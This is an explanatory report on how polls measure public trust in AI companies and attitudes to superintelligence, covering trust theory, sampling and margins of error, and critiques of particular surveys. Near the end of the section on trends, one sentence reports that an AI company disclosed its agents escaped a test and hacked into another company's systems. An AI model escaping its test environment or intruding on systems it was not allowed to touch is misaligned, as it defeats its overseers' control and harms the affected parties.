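# Public Trust in AI Developers and Superintelligence: What Polls, Experiments and Social Media Show, and How Reliable They Are

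## What a poll about AI measures

Public trust in AI developers is people's willingness to rely on the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Researchers study it mainly through opinion polls, most of them in the United States. The same polls often ask about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 24% of American adults have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. That seems to conflict with the 49% who use AI chatbots, which these companies make, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026).

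The conflict is real only if using a product counts as trusting its maker. That depends on what "trust" means, and headline writers use the word in several senses.

### Trust and its neighbours

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a definition from management research that is now widely used: trust is "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control what the other party does.

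Under this definition, people can cooperate with someone they distrust. Mayer and colleagues wrote that this happens when an outside power will punish bad conduct, when nothing important is at stake, or when there is no alternative. All of these conditions fit chatbots. Someone who asks for a recipe risks little, and an office worker whose employer chose the software may have no say. Neither has shown much trust in the people who run the company that makes the chatbot. But some uses carry real risk. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) covers medical advice and emotional support among the reasons for using a chatbot, and a person who acts on a chatbot's medical advice is vulnerable in the sense Mayer and colleagues meant. Chatbot use is therefore weak evidence of trust, and how weak depends on what the chatbot is used for.

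A company is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, whatever people think of it. No opinion poll can measure that. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) uses the word "trustworthy" in its question, but the answers show only how trustworthy the leaders seem to respondents.

Support means backing a particular policy. For example, Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Someone may trust the companies and still want the standards, or distrust the companies but oppose the standards because they distrust the government more.

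Sentiment is how positive or negative an answer is. A question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life measures sentiment about AI in general, and respondents can answer it without thinking of any company. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, a news report on an earlier Quinnipiac poll, describes a fall in sentiment as a fall in trust in its title. Answers to the poll's question about trust in AI-generated information had barely changed in a year, while expectations about whether AI would do more harm than good had worsened. Neither question asked about AI companies.

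Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A survey that is all about AI cannot measure it well, because the questions themselves make respondents think about AI. Someone may answer every question pessimistically but rarely think about AI otherwise. To measure salience, a pollster has to have respondents weigh AI against other issues, such as prices and health care.

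The last of these terms, perceived legitimacy, is the belief that those who make binding decisions have the right to make them. The earlier Quinnipiac poll included a related question about whether the organizations driving AI development represent the respondent's interests. But representing people's interests is different from having the right to decide for them. People accept rulings from judges who do not represent them, and they might deny a company the right to decide on superintelligence even if they thought its leaders meant well.

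### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why people trust one party more than another. They reviewed earlier theories, which named between one and ten causes of trust, and reduced these to three judgements about the party being trusted.

Ability is skill within a particular domain, so an excellent analyst may still be a poor choice to send to an important client. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A firm that pursued profit at all costs would be consistent, but it would still score low on integrity with anyone who rejected that principle.

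These judgements influence one another, but a person can rate a company high on one and low on another. A programmer who uses a chatbot every day might rate its maker's ability high because the chatbot has found faults in her code that she had missed. She might rate the company's benevolence low because she suspects it would trade her privacy for revenue, and its integrity low because she remembers a safety promise that its leaders made and later dropped. If a pollster asks how much she trusts AI companies, she can give only one answer. She might reasonably choose "Not so much", and so might a man who has no view of the company's motives and simply thinks that chatbots get things wrong.

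Better products might win the man's trust but would not win the programmer's. It is therefore hard to tell from a single trust question what would change people's answers. Pew came closer to separating the judgements when it asked people why they do not use chatbots. The possible reasons included doubt about accuracy, which concerns ability, and worry about how their personal information will be used, which has more to do with benevolence and integrity.

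Answers also depend partly on the respondent's general readiness to trust others, which Mayer and colleagues called the propensity to trust. They described it as fairly stable and expected it to matter most when people know little about the other party. Most survey respondents know little about the heads of AI companies, so some of the distrust that pollsters record may be distrust they would express about the leaders of any large industry. Only a comparison with other industries can show how much.

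The model has limits when the trusted party is a company. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for one individual trusting another at work, and benevolence in their sense requires some personal attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé. A firm with hundreds of millions of users has no such tie to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats trust between persons as arguably the dominant paradigm, with trust in institutions as a smaller branch of the subject. Researchers have since applied the model to groups and organizations, where benevolence has to mean something looser, such as care for customers or for the public. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a respondent can believe without contradiction that a company is skilled at building a useful chatbot and doubt that it can keep a superintelligent system under control.

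### Well-placed trust

Company executives and officials often treat low trust as a problem to repair. In a short public talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called the aim of having more trust "stupid". Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. She said the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which means trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. To do this, people need to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. These criteria are close to those of Mayer and colleagues but leave out benevolence.

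O'Neill's complaint about polls follows from this. If a stranger asked whether you trust primary school teachers, the sensible reply would be "to do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Someone answering a poll about teachers, or about the leaders of AI companies, can't reply that way and has to give one answer for everyone in the group and every task.

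In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on audit and accountability, O'Neill made the same point by contrasting attitudes with judgements. A judgement about a particular bank manager can be checked against evidence and found wrong, whereas an attitude to bank managers in general doesn't depend on evidence, which makes it easy to survey but a poor basis for deciding whom to trust. Parents who refused the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine, for example, distrusted something that deserved their trust. Evidence about trustworthiness is far harder to get than evidence about attitudes, partly because the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness.

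A poll can't show whether AI companies deserve trust. If few people trust the companies, they may be untrustworthy or the public may be mistaken, and more polls won't settle which. Polls are still useful, because a government that wants to know whether citizens will accept a decision needs to know their attitudes, well-founded or not.

### From a population to a percentage

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew ran one large survey, and the steps are much the same in other surveys. Pew first defined the population it wanted to describe as people aged 18 and over living in the United States outside institutions. It recruits a standing panel by post, using household addresses chosen at random from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday. This makes the panel a probability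 sample, in which every, or nearly every, member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For the survey of May and June 2026, Pew approached 11,184 panel members, and 9,750 of them answered.

Pew's 87% response rate covers only people who had already joined the panel and stayed in it. Its cumulative rate, which also accounts for people who ignored the first letter or later dropped out, is 3%.

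Poll results also depend on the question and its answer options, and small changes to either can alter what a trend means. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. It changed the question in 2026, so some of the difference between the years may come from the questionnaire. Quinnipiac offered the options "a lot", "some", "not so much" and "none at all", then added the top two together to get its 24%. Most of the people in that group had chosen "some", so readers who consider "some trust" lukewarm will interpret the figure differently from those who count it as trust.

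Finally, pollsters weight the sample to match the population. If people over 65 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else somewhat less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) weighted its sample by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses. If people with strong feelings about technology are more willing to take surveys, and their feelings are unrelated to those traits, weighting will not remove the distortion.

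The margin of error describes how far chance alone could move the result. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people giving an answer, as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. Multiplying by 1.96 widens the range so that, if the pollster repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure.

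Pollsters usually report the margin of error for p = 0.5, where it is largest. With 1,277 respondents, p(1−p)/n is 0.25/1,277, or about 0.000196. Its square root is 0.0140, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The same calculation for 2,000 respondents gives 2.2 points. More than 700 extra interviews reduce the margin by only half a point because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The difference between two polls is less certain than either result alone. For polls of 1,277 and 2,000 people, the margin on the difference is √(2.7² + 2.2²), or about 3.5 points, so sampling error alone could explain a three-point shift.

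Published margins tend to be wider than the formula gives:

| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Margin from the formula | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March, as reported by The Decoder | 1,397 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| CBS News, September | 2,051 | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Pew Research Center, May–June | 9,750 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

When a poll is less precise than its sample size suggests, the usual reason is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others. Pew's 9,750 people give about the precision of a simple random sample half as large. The CBS News survey has a further complication because YouGov, which ran it, draws its samples from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Nobody knows how likely a given American was to be in the panel, so the stated margin of error depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers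 behave like a random sample.

Even a correct margin of error covers only the error that comes from sampling at random. In 1936 *The Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected postcards from 2.3 million voters and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. For a sample that large, the formula gives a margin of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Roosevelt won by a landslide. The prediction was wrong because the magazine had written to people richer than the average voter, and Landon's supporters were more likely to reply.

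### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. O'Neill's talk gives an example of a measure that is reliable but not valid. Pollsters have asked for decades which professions people trust, and the order has hardly changed in twenty years, with journalists and politicians near the bottom and judges and nurses near the top. (The levels of trust are less certain than the order, since her lecture on audit took the polls to show a general decline.) The steady ranking is good evidence that the polls are reliable. But O'Neill calls them "very bad guides" to the trust that people actually place, because pollsters ask about nurses in general, while a patient decides whether to trust a particular nurse with a particular injection.

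The same ranking may be a valid measure of how people feel about nurses as a class, because validity depends on the claim the number is used to support. Quinnipiac's question about AI leaders could produce the same share every month and still be a poor measure of whether people would let a chatbot draft their will, or whether they think its maker should decide when a more powerful model is safe to release.

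### Putting superintelligence into a question

Validity is hardest to ensure when respondents may have no experience of what they are judging. Many people have used a chatbot, but nobody has used a superintelligence, and pollsters cannot assume that respondents know what the word means.

Pollsters can get around this by avoiding the word "superintelligence". Quinnipiac's release refers to "future AI systems" that could threaten human survival, and to "powerful AI systems" whose development companies might stop or slow. These phrases are easy to understand, but respondents may interpret them differently. One may imagine a machine that outthinks every scientist alive, while another imagines next year's version of ChatGPT, and both answers count toward the same percentage. Reporting that percentage as opinion about superintelligence would be a mistake.

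Other pollsters use a term such as "superintelligence" or "superhuman AI" and add a sentence explaining it. Respondents then have roughly the same thing in mind, but for many of them that sentence will be most of what they know about the subject. Their answers may be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no opinion before they were asked. The wording of the explanation can also bias the answers. "AI that could outperform the best doctors and scientists" and "AI that humans might be unable to control" could both introduce the same technology, but they would probably draw different responses.

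Even when pollsters keep the wording fixed from year to year, they may be asking about different things, because "powerful AI" meant something weaker in 2023 than it does in 2026.

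## Polls on trust in AI companies and their leaders

In polls taken between late 2025 and late 2026, the share of Americans who expressed trust in AI companies or their leaders ranged from 15% to 33%, depending on the question.

The lowest figure comes from the largest survey, the Anthropic Public Record, in which only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It drew a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them. Small states were therefore overrepresented, and their responses had to be weighted down. This helps explain why the national margin of error is 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. Anthropic (2026), which commissioned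 and published the survey, is itself an AI company. It had no obvious reason to want a low figure, though it presented the results alongside its own policy proposals.

Bentley University and the polling company Gallup ask about AI in a yearly survey of attitudes to business. The 2026 survey covered 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May, according to Gallup's *Research Hub* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The news site Harici reports that 31% do not trust them at all. That is plausible, since the share was 28% a year earlier, but Harici misdates another Gallup figure in the same article.

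The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 asked about the leaders of AI companies. The university pays for its own polls and uses live telephone interviewers, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *About*. An online Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September asked whether the companies had done enough to prevent harm. The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans had confidence in "tech leaders" in November 2026, a lower share than for the other groups it asked about. Pew gives only the month, but the figure may come from its survey of 10,247 panel members from 9 to 15 November.

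TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons polled had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in autumn 2026. YouGov's question was about liking these companies rather than trusting them.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run by YouGov | 1 Nov–11 Dec 2025; 51,993 US residents aged 16+, online | AI companies, to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
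| Bentley-Gallup, in Gallup | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 US adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% a lot or some; 31% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026; US adults, telephone | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 Sept 2026; 1,277 US adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
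| Pew Research Center | Nov 2026; US adults | Confidence in tech leaders | 33% have confidence |
| YouGov, in TechRadar | Autumn 2026; British adults | Opinion of AI companies | 59% unfavourable |

### Why the percentages differ

Most of these polls differ in several ways at once, so comparing rows of the table can't show which difference explains a gap in results. Comparisons within a single poll avoid this problem because the same people answered in the same weeks.

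In Anthropic's survey, 43% of respondents trusted independent experts with the same task, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies, 19% for state and local government and 15% for AI companies. The companies came last, but the largest gap was the 23 points between experts and the next most trusted groups. Americans who distrust the companies with these decisions will often distrust the government with them too.

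The order of these institutions can differ between surveys. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies have a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, which is better than large technology companies (−18), news organizations (−22) or the federal government. Respondents gave positive net scores only to themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5). Sampling error alone can't easily explain the reversal, since the five-point gap between AI companies and the federal government in Anthropic's survey is far larger than that survey's margin of error. The two surveys used different samples. They also covered different tasks, and someone may want officials to set the rules for AI but still expect them to use it badly.

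Trust in AI itself also depends on the task. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 American citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

Questions about companies vary just as widely in the task they name. On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" That wording names no task, which was O'Neill's complaint about trust polls. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), YouGov combined two tasks in one question, asking Britons how confident they were that AI companies can "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". A person who thinks a company can control its model but can't stop criminals from misusing it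 cannot answer accurately.

The answer scale can change the percentage more than either of these, even when nobody's opinion changes. The 24% in the Quinnipiac University Poll combines the 3% who have "a lot" of trust in AI company leaders with the 21% who have "some". Another 29% chose "not so much" and 45% "none at all". A reporter who counts only "a lot" could write that 3% trust them. One who adds "not so much" to the 24% gets 53%, and could write the technically accurate headline that most Americans have at least a little trust in them.

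How a pollster counts people with no opinion also affects what the results mean. Quinnipiac's figures leave about 2% without an answer, so nearly everyone outside the 24% expressed distrust. Anthropic kept people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in its totals, so some of the 85% who did not say they trust AI companies may have no view, and the whole group should not be reported as distrusting them.

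The highest trust figure in the table, Pew's 33%, is for the broadest group, "tech leaders". That term could bring to mind the head of a phone maker or an online shop, and a respondent who admires one of these may still distrust the people building frontier AI. The 73% from Reuters/Ipsos comes from a question about whether the companies had done enough, which doesn't measure trust. A person could believe that a company means well and still worry that its precautions fall short.

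### Named leaders and other industries

Polls about AI leaders in general leave unclear whom respondents have in mind, but in August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine named people. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds did not trust the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir or SpaceX to expand the use of AI responsibly. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) gives figures for each person from the sample of 1,088. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, at 81%, and lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%. It was slightly higher for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at about 75%, than for Sam Altman of OpenAI, at about 70%.

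Registered voters ranked those two in the opposite order. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a consultancy that advises company leaders on public opinion, covers a survey of 1,566 voters on 2–4 May. Amodei's net rating was −33 and Altman's was −51. The samples differed in age, which may explain some of the reversal, as may the difference between trusting people and having a good opinion of them. Familiarity could also play a part, because respondents who have never heard of Amodei have no reason to dislike him but might well not trust him with something important.

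The same survey asked which of eight technology companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google led with 10%, while 59% chose none of them or were unsure.

In an August 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei described distrust of AI as part of a broader distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He wrote that the causes go back decades and that "AI is just the latest iteration of it". If he is right, polls should find almost as little trust in other industries as in AI.

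About half of Britons also have an unfavourable view of several other large industries. TechRadar gives YouGov's unfavourable ratings as 59% for AI companies, 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers, 50% for both Big Tech and the news media, and 49% for fast food. AI companies' unfavourable rating is thus nine points higher than Big Tech's. Social media companies did worse than AI companies, at 64%, as did tobacco, at 77% in an earlier set of ratings from YouGov (2026). These ratings partly support Amodei's account, but they cover only one country and measure favourability rather than trust.

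British opinion of AI companies also varied with how often people used AI. Among daily users, 41% had a favourable opinion and 34% an unfavourable one. The unfavourable share was 52% among weekly users and 76% among people who had never used AI. TechRadar took this to mean that exposure changes minds, but people who dislike the companies may also avoid their products. Among people who had used AI and stopped, 69% were unfavourable despite having had some exposure.

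### Whether trust is falling

Only repeated identical questions can show whether trust is falling, because a change in wording can look like a change in opinion. This rules out many comparisons. For example, YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies that create* (2025) asked 5,697 British adults in January 2025 about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models". In autumn 2026, YouGov asked about AI companies. Some people may have thought of Microsoft or Google when they read the first wording and of OpenAI when they read the second.

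The most useful series on trust is Bentley-Gallup's. In 2023, 21% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The share reached 31% in May 2025, when Gallup surveyed 3,007 people from its probability-based panel, and fell to 27% in May 2026.

With samples of 3,007 and 3,270, the formula gives a margin of about 2.2 points on the difference between the last two years. Weighting would widen that margin, but it would have to add about 80% before chance alone became a good explanation for a four-point fall. So trust probably fell that year. It was still higher than in 2023, and a writer who started from 2023 could report a rise from the same data.

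Views changed most among adults aged 18 to 29. The share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Estimates for subgroups are less precise, but even if each wave included only 400 young adults, the margin of error on the 10-point fall would be about six points before weighting. The share of this age group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%. Someone who fears that employers will use AI to avoid hiring them might reasonably trust businesses less without feeling any differently about OpenAI or Google. Bentley-Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it doesn't show whether trust in AI developers has fallen.

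Other repeated questions concern sentiment about AI, and they have moved unevenly:

| Repeated question | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023; 31% in 2025 | 39% in May 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 50% in June 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
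| AI is having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion became more negative between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Part of the shift in Quinnipiac's results came from undecided people forming an opinion. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

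The changes in the last two rows of the table are too small to interpret. Pew's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the previous survey was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between them is roughly 2.5 points. For the change between the Reuters/Ipsos polls, it is about four points, so the rise in a month may be due to chance.

Opinion did not worsen on every measure after OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in day-to-day life was slightly lower in September than in March. The latest Bentley-Gallup interviews took place before the disclosure, so they can't show whether it affected trust.

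### Counting mild worry

A second headline finding from Anthropic's survey is that 64% of Americans worry about losing jobs to AI. YouGov gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to flag each one that personally concerned them, then rate how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted the top four points as "worried", including the second-lowest, labelled "somewhat worried".

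This rule treats people who are slightly uneasy in the same way as people who lie awake at night. Suppose that two towns each have 100 residents, who answer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Box 1, not worried | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5, most worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm town | 36 | 50 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Anxious town | 36 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Anthropic's rule counts 64% of each town as worried. A pollster who counted only the two most worried answers would report 6% in the calm town and 50% in the anxious one. Anthropic's 64% could come from either pattern, or anything in between. It would be more precise to report that 64% are at least somewhat worried.

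Anthropic disclosed that it counted "somewhat worried" answers as worried, which is defensible because those people did say they were worried. Even under this rule, only two harms besides job loss worried a majority: becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Most people said they were not worried about the other 17.

The rule can still distort comparisons because it favours harms that worry many people a little over harms that worry fewer people a lot. Respondents cited criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue", but the rule discards the data that would show whether those who feared rogue AI feared it more intensely. It can also hide differences between groups. Anthropic reports that Americans' disagreements across the survey were largely in the intensity of their views, and a single "worried" category removes most of the evidence about intensity.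 On job loss, for example, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans counted as worried, but the two groups may have differed more in how worried they were.

The percentages for hopes and fears also can't be compared, because respondents could choose only three hopes from a list of 17 but as many fears as they liked. Anthropic warns against the comparison. For example, 48% of respondents chose curing diseases as one of their hopes, and anyone who compared that figure with the share who fear for jobs might conclude, without justification, that more Americans fear for jobs than hope for cures.

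### Good for me, bad for society

Results can even change from negative to positive when the question is about AI's effect on the respondent instead of on society. Just Capital, an American non-profit that rates large companies, asks people in its monthly National AI Monitor how they are experiencing AI in their daily lives. In October 2026, it reported a net score of +42 for AI's effect on the respondent. A few weeks earlier, 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had said that AI was having a positive impact on society and 39% a negative one, a net score of −28.

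The different targets may explain part of the 70-point gap, since people can find AI useful themselves and still think it is bad for the country. A fair test would ask one sample the same question about both targets, and Quinnipiac's polls come close. In April 2025, the net score for AI's effect on respondents' own daily lives was −6, and for its effect on education it was −22. In March 2026, the scores were −21 and −37. Both scores fell by 15 points, but people still rated AI's effect on themselves 16 points higher than its effect on education, a difference of less than a quarter of the 70-point gap.

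RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) reports a similar result from another single sample, an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens at the turn of June. Respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy than on their own lives, but their personal expectations were far below +42. The most common answer was "somewhat positive", at 28%, while 35% expected a somewhat or very negative effect. "Very positive" therefore can't have exceeded 28%, so the net score was at most +21.

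Just Capital may also have reached more optimistic people. Just Capital (2026) found in its summer survey that majorities of the public, investors and corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive. Gallup found in May that only 9% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. Another 52% said the harm and good were equal, but among those who took a side, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one. If the monitor draws on people like those in the summer survey, some of its +42 is probably due to a more optimistic sample.

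Recruiting too many heavy AI users can make a poll's sample too optimistic. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people what impact they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years. Overall, 17% expected a positive impact and 42% a negative one, a net score of −25. Among heavy users, the figures were 23% and 34%, a net score of −11. Even a sample made up entirely of heavy users would therefore have raised the score by only 14 points and left it negative.

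Other polls on AI's personal effect show how much remains to be explained:

| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, October | Effect on the respondent | | | +42 |
| SurveyMonkey, July–September | Effect on the respondent's life | 20% | 13% | +7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Future effect on the respondent's daily life | 34% | 53% | −19 |
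| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Effect on the US over ten years | 17% | 42% | −25 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Effect on society | 11% | 39% | −28 |

The online survey company SurveyMonkey asked about much the same thing as Just Capital. Its score was +7, halfway between the Just Capital and Reuters/Ipsos results and 35 points from each. Reuters/Ipsos asked about a different subject, which might explain its gap with SurveyMonkey, though Quinnipiac's smaller gap suggests that the subject explains less than 35 points. The SurveyMonkey and Just Capital questions both concerned the respondent's own life, so a difference in subject can't explain the gap between them.

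The answer options must explain some of the remaining difference, because a net score depends heavily on how easy the pollster makes it to avoid taking a side. SurveyMonkey let people say that AI's effect was both positive and negative, and 38% did, while another 25% were unsure. Among those who took a side, the net score was +21. Counting only those who took a side in the Reuters/Ipsos poll changes its score from −28 to −56, because half of its respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

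The period a question covers may also matter. SurveyMonkey and Just Capital asked about the effects people have had from AI so far, which for many will mean help with an email or a recipe. Quinnipiac asked what AI *will* do in people's daily lives, and the answer was negative even though the question was personal. Fear of unemployment is personal too. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. A woman who saves an hour a day with a chatbot and expects it to replace her within five years could truthfully give Just Capital a positive answer and Quinnipiac a negative one.

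## Polls on superintelligence and the pace of development

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults for Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), covers high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. About 31% of respondents supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and the rest took neither side or had no opinion.

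By 2023, campaign groups were commissioning polls too. One was the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in a 2023 YouGov poll for the institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In another that year, 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Opinion may have hardened since 2018, but these figures can't show by how much, because the 2018 question was about machines that beat the median human, which are far less powerful than a superintelligence. Some of the institute's questions also make one answer very easy to give. It is hard to see why anyone would reject a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, for example,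 which 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute survey

The most detailed survey on the subject comes from another organization with a position on it, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of American adults think superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute believed this was the first large public survey of its kind, although Zhang and Dafoe had asked as many people about a related technology seven years earlier.

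*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which reached them by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is the standard figure for a simple random sample of that size and does not account for weighting.

Few respondents could have had a settled picture of superhuman AI, so the pollster supplied one. They read that the term refers to systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". A list of six abilities followed:

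- making scientific discoveries far beyond human researchers
- inventing new technologies
- planning strategy well enough to outmanoeuvre human organizations
- improving themselves and designing better AI
- solving old problems in mathematics and philosophy
- running complex systems such as global shipping

Respondents then read that several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had said they intended to build such systems. They also read that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of "expert-level AI", which an earlier passage had described as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts. The description ended with the views of proponents, who expected "enormous benefits", and critics, who warned of "extreme risks".

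Bryson Gillette sorted respondents who had an opinion into three groups based on their answers to the main question. It labeled people "not bought in" if they would never develop the technology, or would do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. It labeled people "bought in" if they would leave development to normal business processes or wanted the technology as quickly as possible. The rest were "ambiguous".

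| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once shown safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total "not bought in" | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who would never accept superhuman AI with the 34% who oppose it for now but would accept it under some conditions. It would be equally correct to add the 34% to the 16% who support it, and report that half of Americans would accept superhuman AI under some conditions while only 30% never would.

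It is also unclear what would satisfy the 34%. Bryson Gillette describes the condition as confirmation that the technology can be controlled and made safe, while the institute describes it as scientific agreement that this is possible. One respondent might want a few months of testing, and another might want a proof that nobody will ever produce. The condition is also hard to reject, because most people would want a technology checked for safety before it is used, even if they knew nothing about it.

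The institute's figure for support of the status quo is less fair. It reports that only 5% support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but this counts only people who wanted the technology as quickly as possible. About 11% would leave it to normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Together, these groups make up the 16% who favored superhuman AI.

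### What the description and the sponsor may have done

Much of the description is neutral or even favourable to the technology, but two parts could have made respondents more cautious. One is the claim that AI could outmanoeuvre human organizations, for example in a military campaign. The other is the forecast that AI would improve rapidly, in months or weeks, after reaching expert level. Researchers disagree about how fast this would happen, but respondents read only the view of those who expect a rapid change.

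The stronger wording used for superhuman AI may also explain part of the difference between the table's two columns. The description of expert-level AI mentioned "many benefits" and "significant risks", while the description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. The share of respondents who would never develop the technology was 17% for expert-level AI and 30% for superhuman AI. Respondents did distinguish between the two, but these results can't show whether they were reacting to the wording or to the abilities described.

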